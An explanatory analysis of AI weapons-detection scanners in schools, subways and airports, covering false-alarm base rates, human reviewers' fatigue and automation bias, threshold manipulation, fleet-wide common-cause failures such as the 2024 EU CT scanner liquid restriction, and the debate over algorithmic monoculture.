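The scanner is still useful. Staff who searched people at random would need about 100,000 searches to find each weapon, compared with 2,200 if they searched only the people the scanner flags. That benefit may justify a false alarm that delays a student by 20 seconds. It is much harder to justify one that brings armed police, as happened at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, where officers handcuffed a student after a false alarm over a bag of chips.

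A second check helps a great deal if it is accurate and makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose that a reviewer dismisses 99 percent of the false alarms and keeps 95 percent of the true ones. About 200 false alarms and 8.6 true ones remain, so about one in 24 is real. Review makes an alarm about 90 times more likely to be real, but the reviewer also dismisses an average of just under 0.5 weapons that the scanner had flagged.

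TSA found roughly one firearm per 110,000 passengers in 2022. Vendor figures in Evolv's *Building Safer Experiences for Millions Worldwide* imply about one knife per 58,000 visits to schools and colleges, based on more than 173 million education visitors screened in the first half of 2026 and more than 3,000 knives tagged in schools. These figures count only weapons that were found. The true base rate is higher because some weapons got through, but nobody knows how many.

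### Alarm counts from schools, stations and cameras

Published figures from working systems differ by a factor of 20 or more, partly because they count different things.

| System | Whose count | What went through | Alarms | What turned up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolv gates, pilot at six Baltimore City high schools | School district | Over 73,000 scans | Over 17,500 (24%) | 10 weapons |
| Evolv gates, 27 Baltimore City high schools | School district | About 14,000 entries a morning | About 30%, or 4,200 a morning | No guns in one school year, one BB gun by January 2026 in the next |
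| Evolv scanners, 20 New York subway stations, 2024 | Police | 2,749 scans | 130 (4.7%) | 12 knives, no guns |
| Evolv bag scanner, one South Carolina high school | Vendor | Over 336,000 bags | 1.5%, or about 5,000 | Not part of the figure |
| ZeroEyes cameras across the US, 2026 | Vendor | No count | About 4,000, after human review | Over 160 police apprehensions |

The Baltimore City pilot is the most useful of these because it has counts of people, alarms and weapons. Baltimore Fishbowl's *Baltimore City considers new weapons detection system for all public high schools* quotes the district's communications director as saying that 1 percent of alerts, or ten cases, turned up a weapon. But ten out of 17,500 alerts is 0.06 percent, or one in 1,750, so at least one of these figures is wrong. The figures were public while the district was considering the product. The school board approved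 a four-year, $5.46 million contract in February 2024 without discussion, according to Government Technology.

The later Baltimore figures come from a local radio station, WCBM, which reported what school officials told a city council subcommittee. WCBM attributes the 14,000 daily entries and the 30 percent alert rate to a pilot program, but it also gives the current total of 53 systems at 27 high schools. If the figures describe those 53 systems, each one averages about 79 alerts every morning. At one minute per alert, that is about an hour and 20 minutes of checking at each gate, mostly during the short rush before classes. Most of the alerts were for glasses cases, laptops and water bottles. The reported finds include only guns, so knives may be missing from the count.

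A low number of finds doesn't show whether the gates work. The gates may have found few guns because few students brought one, because students who carry guns stopped bringing them, or because the gates missed them. The log would look the same in all three cases, and only sending test weapons through the gates can rule out the last. People do sometimes carry guns into schools. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) describes a district whose AI detection system identified six real firearms.

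ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* reports the police department's count of 118 false positives in 2,749 scans, or 4.29 percent. An opinion piece from Roosevelt House, a public policy institute at Hunter College, puts the false positive rate at 90 percent. Both figures are correct, but they have different denominators. The police divided the false positives by the number of scans, which gives a figure close to the false alarm rate as this reference uses the term. The opinion piece divided them by the 130 alarms, which gives the share of alarms that were wrong.

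Even the 12 "true" alarms are doubtful. Insurance Journal's *AI Weapons Scanners in NYC Subway Found Zero Guns in Month Test* (2024) reports that the police wouldn't say whether the knives were illegal or were tools, such as pocket knives, that riders may carry. If all the knives were legal, every alarm in the pilot was arguably false.

The pilot found no guns, but it was far too small to measure a base rate like the one in the worked example. If one rider in 1,000 had carried a gun and the scanners had caught every gun, there would still have been a 6 percent chance of finding none in 2,749 scans. The police statement also omitted the number of riders who refused a search, and anyone with a gun had an obvious reason to refuse.

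The lowest rate in the table comes from Evolv's (2026) case study of its bag scanner at Byrnes High School. It is an alert rate, so it includes any real finds, and it covers bags, whereas the Baltimore figures cover people walking through gates with their belongings. Evolv notes in a footnote that alert rates vary with a venue's policies, the sensitivity setting and clutter. The trade publication IPVM has put Evolv's false alarm rate at 5 to 60 percent. A buyer can expect its own site to fall somewhere in that range but would need a trial to find out where.

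The ZeroEyes alerts that KTNV reports have already passed human review, so the count excludes the images reviewers dismissed. Nobody has published how many there were. The number could be very large, because the software can make a mistake on every frame it checks. If a site runs 100 cameras for eight hours a day and the software checks one frame per second from each, it checks 2.88 million frames a day. Even a false alarm rate of one in a million frames would then produce about three false alarms a day.

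Definitions of a correct alarm also differ. A ZeroEyes spokesperson told Undark that the company had identified more than 1,000 "fake and real guns", which counts detecting a replica as a success. The difference between a replica and a real gun matters to a school deciding whether to call the police. Items mistakenly flagged in the Robinson school district include a toy gun at a basketball game, a prop sword from the theater and a color guard rifle, according to Education Week (2025). Software that flags a convincing toy gun is working as its makers intended, but staff still have to deal with an alarm over a harmless object.

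Some districts publish even less. NBC Chicago obtained data from Rockford, Illinois, showing that Evolv's scanners found five knives and repeatedly raised alarms on devices such as laptops. The district spent more than $2.5 million on scanners for five high schools. Without the number of alarms, the five knives found can't be compared with Baltimore's results.

### The trouble with "95 percent accuracy"

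Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania tried a newer kind of detector in 2026. CurvePoint places small sensors near the entrance, and its Wi-AI software looks for patterns in how people and the things they carry disturb Wi-Fi signals. CBS News' *Hempfield Area School District delays rollout of AI weapon detection system* reports that the district planned to launch the system in late September but put it on hold. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that the system confused weapons with binders, metal water bottles and battery packs.

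The district had hoped for 95 percent accuracy. The superintendent said the result was "not near 95%", and CurvePoint's chief executive replied that the school had been a testing site, not an operational deployment. Neither gave a false alarm rate or a detection rate.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is a poor target for a weapons detector. If one student in 100,000 is armed, a detector that never alarms is 99.999 percent accurate and finds no weapons. Even a detector that met a 95 percent accuracy target would be wrong about one student in 20, so a school of 1,000 would have around 50 false alarms every morning.

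### People who answer alarms that are nearly always false

People who have answered many false alarms are expected to respond to the next one more slowly, less thoroughly or not at all, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton had students work on a demanding task while alarms of differing reliability went off. About nine in ten students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, answering a larger share when more of them were true. About one in ten answered nearly all or nearly none.

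Matching the rate of proper responses to the rate of real alarms is a bad strategy for weapons. If one alarm in 2,200 is real and staff respond properly to one in 2,200, they will almost certainly miss the real one.

False alarms may also affect how people respond when no alarm sounds. Researchers distinguish compliance, acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, assuming all is well when it doesn't. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, gave 32 students a tracking task and a set of gauges to monitor with an automated aid. An aid prone to false alarms hurt overall performance more than one prone to misses. It reduced both compliance and reliance, while the miss-prone aid appeared to affect only reliance.

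The best evidence that frequent false alarms need not make people ignore true ones comes from people doing their real jobs. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) analysed 495 warnings that two aircraft were getting too close. Forty-five percent were false, and the share ranged from 28 to 58 percent across control centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the study found no sign that they ignored true alerts or reacted more slowly. They had often begun to fix the problem before the alert.

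A school gate is very different from that control room. Controllers can check an alert against a radar picture they are already watching, and more than half of their alerts were true. Staff at a gate have no independent view of what is in the bag, and perhaps one alert in thousands is true. The laboratory results are probably a better guide to school gates, but students in an experiment have nothing at stake, and we can only guess how large the effect is at a real door.

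Staff can't easily ignore an alarm, because the procedure requires them to check the bag. If they become less diligent, they would more likely rush the check than skip it. Suppose they find 95 percent of the weapons in flagged bags when they search properly and 60 percent when they hurry. If the scanner detects 90 percent of weapons, the checkpoint finds 86 percent of them in the first case and 54 percent in the second, although the software's test results are the same in both.

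### Looking for something that is almost never there

Officers who view images face a related problem even without an alarm, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools among overlapping, partly transparent objects, a rough imitation of an X-rayed bag. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16 percent when 10 percent did, and 30 percent when 1 percent did.

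Fleck and Mitroff questioned whether people miss rare targets because they fail to see them. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), they let people take back their last answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared. They concluded that people in the earlier experiment had got into a rhythm of pressing "absent" and pressed it too soon. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in *Even in Correctable Search, Some Types of Rare Targets Are Frequently Missed* (2009) that the effect persisted when the pictures were as complicated as baggage images. The reply matters more for checkpoints, but the earlier result is a good reason to let officers call back a bag they have just cleared.

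Experiments that Wolfe and colleagues published in 2007 traced most of the effect to a shift in people's own threshold. When tools were rare, people could tell them from other objects as well as before, but they wanted stronger evidence before reporting one. They missed more tools and raised fewer false alarms, as happens when an operator raises the threshold on a machine. Several attempts to talk or train people out of this failed, but short bursts of practice in which targets were common, with feedback after each answer, helped.

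Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) tested 125 newly trained TSA officers on simulated bags as part of their final evaluation. The officers found more of the threats when half of the bags held one than when 5 percent or fewer did, and they did better on rare threats after a short run of bags in which threats were common. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added mammograms with known diagnoses to the normal work of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed about 30 percent of the cancers in those images, compared with about 12 percent for the same images in a test where half showed cancer.

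Image-on-alarm-only screening raises the share of real threats among the images officers see, in the worked example from one in 100,000 to one in 2,200, or about 45 times. That is still far below the 1 percent at which people in the 2005 experiment missed 30 percent of targets, so officers remain in the range where rare threats go unnoticed. Test images could bring them out of it. If the system adds 400 images with projected weapons to every 20,000 flagged ones, about 2 percent of the images officers see contain a weapon, and the operator can continuously measure how many they miss.

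Officers can also trust the software too much. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid that prompted them when something needed attention. When the aid failed to prompt, those students responded correctly to 59 percent of events, compared with 97 percent for students who had only the instruments. Experience reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings from what they believed was an AI system. The most experienced readers rated 82 percent correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong, while the least experienced fell from 80 percent to 20 percent.

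An officer can distrust a scanner's alarms and still trust it when it stays silent. Officers learn from repeated false alarms that most alarms are wrong, but they rarely find out that the scanner has missed a weapon, because the weapon normally leaves the building unnoticed.

### Alarms as an attacker's second route

An attacker who can't hide a weapon from the software may still get it through by causing enough false alarms to tire the people who answer them or push managers to raise the threshold. In the model at the start of this section, a site that responds to complaints by cutting its false alarm rate from 2 percent to 0.1 percent goes from missing one armed person in ten to missing four in ten. Raising the threshold also makes it easier to hide a weapon from the software. The knife in the backpack scored 0.83, so an attacker has to lower its score by more than 0.23 to get below a threshold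 of 0.60, but by only a little more than 0.13 to get below 0.70.

Ordinary false alarms already produce this kind of pressure. In April 2026, Pinellas County, Florida, tried weapon detectors at two high schools. FOX 13's *Pinellas County high schools halt weapon detector pilot program* describes long lines and frequent alarms on laptops, scissors and metal water bottles. A parent said that some students had stopped bringing their school computers. Students said that staff sometimes turned the detectors off to keep the lines moving, and a detector that is off misses every weapon, whatever its threshold.

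The district ended the pilot after ten days, and the superintendent gave upcoming exams as the reason. Tampa Bay 28's *Pinellas school leaders to give update on weapons detection system* reports complaints about lines and false alarms, and the district's finding that "the technology's sensitivity had to be adjusted". The article doesn't specify the direction, but the complaints about false alarms suggest the sensitivity needed to be lowered. Each checkpoint also needed three to four employees, which the security director said would take too many adults out of hallways and classrooms (Solochek, 2026, *Weapon detection system too costly, Pinellas school officials say*).

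As far as public accounts show, nobody caused any of that on purpose. There is also no publicly documented case of someone deliberately flooding a weapons scanner with false alarms to wear down its staff or get its sensitivity reduced. The closest is an incident at a middle school near Orlando in December 2025, when, according to Power Broker Magazine, a student held a clarinet like a rifle and an automated system set off a "Code Red". The magazine gives no motive, and the student is at least as likely to have been fooling around as testing the system.

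The lack of known cases is weak reassurance, because such an attack would be hard to recognise. A few deliberate alarms would be hard to notice among 4,200 a morning in Baltimore. They would stand out at a site with five alarms a day, so keeping false alarms low would make the attack easier to spot as well as shortening queues. The attack would also take patience and expose the attacker's belongings to repeated inspection, so it would be of little use to a one-time attacker but could suit someone who passes through the same door every day.

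Operators can control changes to the threshold more easily than they can keep staff attentive. When alarms rise suddenly, staff should find out which items and people account for the rise before anyone changes the setting. They should record who made any change, why, and when it will end, and check that the scanner detects the site's test weapons at the new setting before relying on it. The contract should hold the vendor to the same rules, since a remote adjustment that reduces alarms may also stop the scanner from detecting knives, and the school would notice only that mornings had become easier.

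## Estimating the chance that many scanners fail together

A vendor that can remotely lower the sensitivity of one school's gates can probably do it for every school it serves, and a mistake would then affect all of them at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause, such as a shared software fault, disables many systems together. The operator of a single scanner can do little about it, but a school district, a state or a national screening agency can do more if it has some idea of how much of its risk is shared across its scanners.

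Scanners that share a fault may stop working, raise false alarms at many sites at once (correlated false alarms), or miss the same threat. Staff notice a broken scanner within minutes and a surge of alarms within a morning, but a whole fleet can miss the same threat for years before anyone finds out.

### What scanners may share

Scanners from different brands can run the same software. On ECAC's list of cabin-bag scanners from September 2025, Analogic's ConneCT and Rapiscan's 920CT each appear in eleven configurations. The algorithm version numbers match in all eleven pairs, from 9.04 to 9.23.05, and so do the trays. A machine from Gilardoni and one from Leidos also have the same algorithm and hardware numbers. ECAC doesn't explain the matches, but the most likely reason is that the two companies in each pair sell the same design. An airport that bought a ConneCT and a 920CT to spread its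 risk would probably have bought the same detector twice.

| What sites may share | How it could make them fail together | What an operator can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | A design fault reaches every customer | The model and algorithm version of every scanner |
| Training data | Models miss the threats that the images left out | Where the images came from and who else uses them |
| Software updates | A bad version arrives everywhere at once | The right to delay any change, including changes to data files |
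| Certification tests | Every product passes a test that omits the same threat | Results on threats outside the standard |
| Thresholds | One default setting suits few of the sites | Who can change the setting, and for how many sites at once |
| What people carry | A newly popular item sets off alarms everywhere | A log of which items cause alarms at each site |

People's belongings can cause correlated false alarms even when no scanner is faulty. If a district gives every student the same new laptop and it sets off the gates, every school will have false alarms on the first day of term. Buying gates from several vendors might not help, because different makes may all react to the same laptop.

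Training data can create a new link between competitors, who can all request the same set of synthetic X-ray images that DHS released in 2026, according to FedScoop. The current set is too small to shape many products. But if it grows and the images differ from real bags in some consistent way, several vendors' models could learn the same mistake.

### Why buyers end up with the same suppliers

Some of the concentration comes from mergers. ECAC lists scanners under Leidos that used to belong to L3 Technologies, and one under Smiths Detection that used to belong to Morpho Detection. Purchasing also contributes. When TSA chose its CT suppliers in 2023, it gave each of the three sizes to a single company. Such machines are also expensive to replace. According to ACI EUROPE's *Changes to EU regulation restrict the use of new generation baggage scanners* (2024), the newest cabin-bag scanners cost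 eight times as much to buy, on average, as conventional X-ray machines, and four times as much to operate and maintain. ACI EUROPE represents airports and was objecting to a new restriction at the time, but few airports would switch supplier lightly at anything near those prices.

State mandates may do the same for schools. Blad reported in March 2026 that lawmakers in Georgia, South Carolina and Rhode Island were considering bills to require weapons detection at the entrances of all public schools. Georgia's bill had passed the House. It would allow traditional metal detectors and wands, which would preserve some variety, but most of the debate was about AI systems. A mandate makes every district in a state buy scanners at about the same time, and a district in a hurry is likely to buy what its neighbours already have. One district's decision can also cover many schools, such as the 109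 in Cobb County, Georgia.

School districts tend to keep a scanning system once they have bought it. After the FTC case, Evolv offered 65 districts the option to end their contracts early, and five asked to do so. The other 60 may have been satisfied, or they may have had no replacement available in the middle of a school year.

Turnkey contracts could concentrate the market further. Under TSA's voluntary Gold+ programme, the agency wants vendors to supply and maintain airports' screening technology and provide the workforce. These details come from a draft work statement reported by FedScoop and may change. A contractor that ran several airports would have good reason to use the same scanners, training and procedures at all of them. But TSA now buys for the whole country, so Gold+ could increase the variety of equipment in American airports if rival contractors made different choices.

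### The same average and a much worse day

Suppose that a fleet has 1,000 scanners, and that each has a 1 percent chance of failing on any given day (an invented figure). If the failures are independent, an average of 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 scanners fail each day. The standard deviation, which measures how far a typical day strays from the average, is

√(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 3.1

So between 1 and 20 scanners fail almost every day. The chance that 100 or more fail on the same day is less than one in 10⁶².

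Now suppose that a tenth of each scanner's risk comes from a cause that stops the whole fleet. Reliability engineers call this share β (beta). The chance of a fleet-wide failure on a given day is

c = βp = 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001

On all other days, the scanners fail independently, each with a probability q that keeps its total risk at 1 percent:

c + (1 − c)q = 0.01, so q ≈ 0.00901

The average is still 10 failures a day, because 0.001 × 1,000 + 0.999 × 9.01 = 10. But all 1,000 scanners fail together about once every 1,000 days (2.7 years), and the standard deviation rises from 3 to 31.

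| Shared part of the risk (β) | Average failures a day | Failures on an ordinary day | All 1,000 fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | Never, in practice |
| 1% | 10 | 9.9 | Once in 10,000 days |
| 10% | 10 | 9.0 | Once in 1,000 days |
| 50% | 10 | 5.0 | Once in 200 days |

In every row of this table, a vendor can truthfully promise that each scanner works 99 percent of the time, so the promise gives a buyer no information about β.

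A fleet's own record gives little evidence either. With β at 10 percent, there is a 69 percent chance that a whole year passes without a fleet-wide failure (0.999³⁶⁵), and nobody would notice that an ordinary day brings nine failures when the average is ten. An operator would have to wait about eight years for a 95 percent chance of seeing a fleet-wide failure. One year without any rules out, at 95 percent confidence, only a rate above about one every 120 days. The estimate therefore has to come mostly from what the scanners share, and an operator should try several values of β to check whether its plans still work when β is high.

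This daily calculation suits scanners that stop working. A shared blind spot is different because it arrives with a software version and lasts until somebody finds it. Suppose a vendor releases four updates a year, each with a 1 percent chance of making every scanner miss some kind of threat. Over ten years, the chance that at least one update does so is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33 percent. If each blind spot lasts six months, all the scanners share one about 2 percent of the time, on average.

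### Two layers that miss the same weapons

The same problem arises within one checkpoint. Suppose that a bag passes two layers of screening and each misses 10 percent of threats. If the misses are independent, both layers miss 0.10 × 0.10 = 1 percent. In general, for miss rates p₁ and p₂,

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ (rho) is the correlation between the misses. It is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when both layers always miss the same threats. With ρ at 0.5, the two layers together miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5 percent.

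| Correlation of misses | Threats that both layers miss | Share of the first layer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

A correlation of only 0.1 nearly doubles the number of weapons that get through. Some correlation is normal, because a knife seen edge-on in a crowded bag is hard for any detector or officer to spot.

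The formula also applies to the choice between having an officer view every image and having the officer view only alarms. In the earlier example, software that missed 10 percent of threats and an officer who missed 20 percent would together miss 2 percent if their misses were independent. If their misses correlate at 0.5, they miss 8 percent together, so having the officer view only alarms raises the figure by only 2 points, to 10 percent.

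Unlike β, this correlation is easy to measure. The operator sends the same test threats through both layers and counts the ones that both miss. With 200 threats and miss rates of 10 percent, the expected count is 2 if the misses are independent and 11 if they correlate at 0.5, a difference that is unlikely to arise by chance. Testers should count ordinary threats and deliberate deceptions separately, because a deception designed to fool neural networks may well get past two of them together, even if their misses on ordinary threats are nearly independent.

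### How Europe's airports lost the same ability together

CT scanners that meet the EU's C3 standard can screen bags with laptops and liquids still inside, so airports that installed them could drop the 100 ml limit on bottles. Within a few months in 2024, those airports lost that option.

The European Commission imposed the first restriction on 23 April, in *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/1177* (2024). It applied to a single configuration, Smiths Detection's HI-SCAN 6040 CTiX running detection algorithm 20-50-00. The Commission had received technical information that this configuration did not meet the required performance on liquids, aerosols and gels. It suspended the configuration's EU Stamp, which it can do without notice, but let airports keep using the machines for containers of up to 330 ml.

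Britain went further in June. The Department for Transport announced in its *DfT statement on airport liquid restrictions* (2024) that the 100 ml limit would return on 9 June at six regional airports where the new checkpoints were in full operation, while "further improvements" took place. Taylor reports in the trade magazine Travel Weekly that airports had less than two days' notice. He presumes that the department acted on the same information as the Commission, though it never gave a reason. The six airports handle 6 percent of UK passengers and were the ones that had met the government's 1 June deadline for installing the scanners.

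On 29 July the European Commission extended the limit to every C3 scanner with an EU Stamp from before 1 August, regardless of manufacturer. From 1 September none of them were allowed to screen containers larger than 100 ml. The Commission said that information validated by ECAC's member states and laboratories indicated that the existing configurations needed revision "in order to improve their performance". It called the limit precautionary, and Passenger Terminal Today quotes it as saying that the measure addressed a temporary technical issue and was "not in response to any new threat".

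The scanners kept working, but they weren't good enough at detecting some threat in larger containers, and one rule then applied to all of them. Nothing in these texts suggests an attack or a wave of false alarms. The Commission hasn't published what the shortfall was, and the texts don't make clear whether every maker's scanners had it or whether the Commission limited some only as a precaution.

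If every maker's scanners had the shortfall, the tests are an obvious possible cause, because the competing products had them in common. The scanners on ECAC's list that meet standard C3 come from at least six brands, and the earliest of those approvals dates from January 2018, so a shared weakness could have gone unnoticed for more than six years. If some makers' scanners had no shortfall, the common cause for them was the rule itself. Either way, an airport that had bought a different brand to spread its risk still had to go back to requiring small bottles.

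Regulators cleared the scanners one manufacturer at a time. Britain recertified the Smiths scanners in April 2025, according to ACI EUROPE's *Europe's airports issue stark warning* (2025), and the EU lifted its limit for them in July. ECAC's *Explosive detection systems for cabin baggage (EDSCB)* (2025), a letter to Smiths, lists three revised configurations that may screen containers of up to 2 litres. The three have different trays but run the same algorithm, 20-71-00. The UK had submitted the test reports on behalf of six countries, including the United States, under an exceptional procedure that ECAC adopted in March. In July, airports with other makers' scanners still had no date for a test.

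A single new algorithm version got the Smiths scanners working properly again, so they all share one algorithm once more. Other large airports use the same hardware. Heathrow's rollout, for example, includes the HI-SCAN 6040 CTiX, according to Scientific American. A shared algorithm is hard to avoid because every airport wanted the first version that passed.

This case is better evidence of how such a failure happens than of how often it happens. One fleet-wide restriction in about six and a half years suggests a rate of one every six or seven years, but with only one event, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from one in 250 years to nearly one a year.

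### One update, millions of computers

European scanners lost an ability over months, but a shared software update can cause a failure within minutes. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to the Windows computers it protects. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed about 8.5 million computers, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to fix many of the crashed machines by hand.

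CrowdStrike later explained that the update was a data file of detection rules, and that one rule used a twenty-first input when the program supplied only twenty. The program read past the end of its memory and crashed. Earlier rules of the same type hadn't used that input, so the fault had stayed hidden, and the company's checking tool passed the file. CrowdStrike sent it to every customer at once. Some customers had chosen to run an older version of the program as a precaution, but that setting didn't cover data files, so they got the faulty file too.

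This wasn't a scanner failure, but scanner operators can check their own contracts for a similar gap. A contract that lets the operator delay "software updates" may not cover new thresholds, new lists of items to ignore or other data the vendor can send at any time. Airports have some protection because a new detection algorithm needs its own approval. School gates and gun-detection cameras have no equivalent, so the contract matters more there.

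Updating a few scanners first limits the damage from a bad update. If a vendor updates 10 scanners out of 1,000 and waits a week, a crash or a flood of false alarms during that week affects 1 percent of the fleet. To catch an update that makes scanners miss more weapons, the operator also has to send test threats through the first ten. If an update cut the detection rate from 95 to 80 percent, the scanners would miss about 12 of 59 test threats, compared with about 3 before the update.

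### The argument over monoculture

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or on shared components. The name comes from farming, where a region that plants one crop can lose all of it to one disease. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) argued in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that algorithmic monoculture can do harm even without a comparable shock.

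In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that ranks them more accurately. The firms choose in random order, each taking the best remaining candidate on its list. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under fairly mild conditions, at some level of algorithm accuracy each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would make better hires on average if neither used it. When both use the algorithm, the firm that picks second takes the next name on the same list, which has the same mistakes. A separate ranking, though less accurate, would add new information.

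The theorem's reasoning applies when a bag is checked twice, though the theorem itself doesn't carry over to a fleet of scanners because airports don't compete for bags. Suppose a site can choose between one model that misses 8 percent of threats and two models that each miss 10 percent, independently of each other. Running the better model twice on the same image still misses 8 percent, because the second check repeats the first. Running both weaker models misses 1 percent.

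Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, widened the idea from identical algorithms to shared parts. They measured how much more often every system fails the same person than chance would predict:

H = P(all systems fail) / (product of the systems' separate failure rates)

An H of 1 means the systems fail together as often as independent ones would. The two layers with correlated misses have an H of 5.5 / 1 = 5.5. H can be very large for very accurate systems. If two scanners each miss 0.1 percent of threats, H is 500 even though only 0.05 percent of threats get past both. An operator should therefore look at the joint miss rate as well as H.

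Bommasani and colleagues expected shared parts to raise H. On three datasets used in fairness research, models that shared training data did reliably fail more of the same people. Sharing a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed effects. Failures overlapped more when developers left the foundation model unchanged and trained only a small final layer on top than when they retrained the whole model. If this holds for X-ray images, two vendors that start from the same public model may or may not miss the same weapons, and a buyer would have to run the same test threats through both products to find out.

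Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, asked whether developers can avoid shared failures when they have only one dataset. Their answer depends on where the mistakes come from. Training a neural network involves random choices, such as its starting values. If a mistake comes from an unlucky choice, training several models on the same data with different random choices can help a great deal. If a learning method is stable enough, meaning that with the same random choices it nearly always gives the same answer on other samples of data, then for most samples

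P(all k models fail on x) ≤ (2q + √r)ᵏ

q is the chance that a single model gets item x wrong, and r is the chance that the answer changes when the sample changes. If q is 5 percent and r is 1 percent, the bound for three models is (0.1 + 0.1)³, or 0.8 percent.

Retraining on the same data doesn't fix a mistake caused by something missing from that data. Suppose that one kind of weapon appears in one in 1,000 of the images that developers could collect. A dataset of 1,000 images has a 37 percent chance of containing none (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and then every model trained on it may miss that weapon. Cutting the chance to 5 percent takes about 3,000 images, and to 0.1 percent about 6,900. Cohen and colleagues conclude that running several models on shared data "provides false security unless backed by genuinely independent data streams".

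The proofs concern yes-or-no decisions about items that turn up at random, so they offer no guarantee against an attacker who searches for a weakness. For ordinary threats, though, the result applies directly to scanners, because realistic images of weapons in bags are scarce and developers may share them. Two vendors with separate collections of threat images give an operator more protection than two that trained different networks on the same collection.

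Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, defend monoculture against most objections, although Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper. They write mainly about hiring. The best-known objection is that a shared algorithm shuts the same people out of every job. They reply that the number of jobs doesn't change, so the same number of people go without a job whether or not firms share an algorithm. They concede that this reply fails if every firm hires anyone who scores above a fixed threshold, because a candidate is then more likely to find a job somewhere when firms use different algorithms.

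Checkpoints work the same way, since any number of bags may pass, and the person whose chances improve with variety may be an attacker. Suppose that a deception has a 10 percent chance of beating each model. If ten sites share one model, the deception works at all ten sites 10 percent of the time and at none of them otherwise. If the ten sites use unrelated models, it has a 65 percent chance of working at one or more sites (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Either way, it beats one site in ten on average. Variety therefore makes a deception more likely to work somewhere but much less likely to work everywhere.

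Hedden and Raghavan also point out that a single algorithm can contain several. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, they compared firms that shared one noisy estimate of each candidate, firms that each had their own, and firms that shared the average of all the separate estimates. Firms sharing the average made the best hires, firms with separate estimates did almost as well, and firms sharing one estimate did worse. Scanners could combine models in the same way. If three models whose mistakes are unrelated each miss 10 percent of threats and raise false alarms on 5 percent of harmless bags, a scanner that alarms when at least two detect a threat misses 2.8 percent and raises false alarms on 0.7 percent. The gain shrinks as the models' mistakes become more alike. A combination of models can also still be deceived. In the tests of adversarial clothing, one pattern designed against three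 detectors together also worked against several others.

They add that markets limit the damage, because a firm that spots good candidates whom everyone else overlooks will profit. That argument is weaker for scanners, because a vendor whose product finds weapons that its rivals miss has trouble proving it. Detection standards and test results are mostly secret, and buyers seldom learn what any scanner missed.

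The objection Hedden and Raghavan take most seriously is that a shared algorithm explores too little. In their simulations, groups that learned separately identified the better of two options more reliably than one group that shared all its information, because early bad luck could lead the whole sharing group to abandon the better option permanently. Scanners could have a similar problem. If every site runs the same model and it can't detect a new kind of concealed weapon, no site will catch one, and nobody will know to look. With several models in use, one site may catch it and warn the others.

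### One well-tested model or several

A fleet that runs one model can spend its whole testing budget on that model. About 3,000 trials without a miss support a detection rate of 99.9 percent. If those trials are split among five models, each gets about 600, which supports only 99.5 percent. With a single model, one fix also works at every site, officers who move between sites already know the equipment, and there is only one algorithm to investigate when something goes wrong.

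Running different software on different scanners makes it less likely that all of them fail together, but it doesn't reduce the average number of failures. Suppose the 1,000 scanners consist of four equal groups with unrelated software, each with a 0.1 percent chance a day of a fault that stops the whole group. Some group then fails about once in 250 days, which stops 250 scanners, and all four fail together about once in a trillion days. If all 1,000 scanners ran the same software with the same fault rate, they would all fail about once in 1,000 days. Both fleets therefore lose one scanner a day to shared faults on average. The four groups are better only if losing every scanner is more than four times as bad as losing a quarter of them. For an airport network it probably is, because travellers and staff can move to another lane or terminal when some scanners still work.

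The advantage also disappears if the extra models are worse. If dividing the test budget doubled each group's chance of a shared fault, the fleet would lose twice as many scanners to shared faults on average, though each fault would disable fewer scanners. As in the European case, one regulation can also stop all four groups at once, whatever their software.

Whether to vary scanners within a checkpoint or between sites depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who wants to reach any flight can choose among airports, and a passenger who clears security at one can often connect at another without a second search. Using different scanners at different airports therefore mainly gives an attacker more places to try, and combining different kinds of sensor at each checkpoint protects the network better. A student who brings a knife to school can rarely choose which school, so if neighbouring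 schools use different products, a trick that spreads among students will work at fewer of them. A school district might reasonably accept the extra cost of running two products, though fewer of its staff would learn each one.

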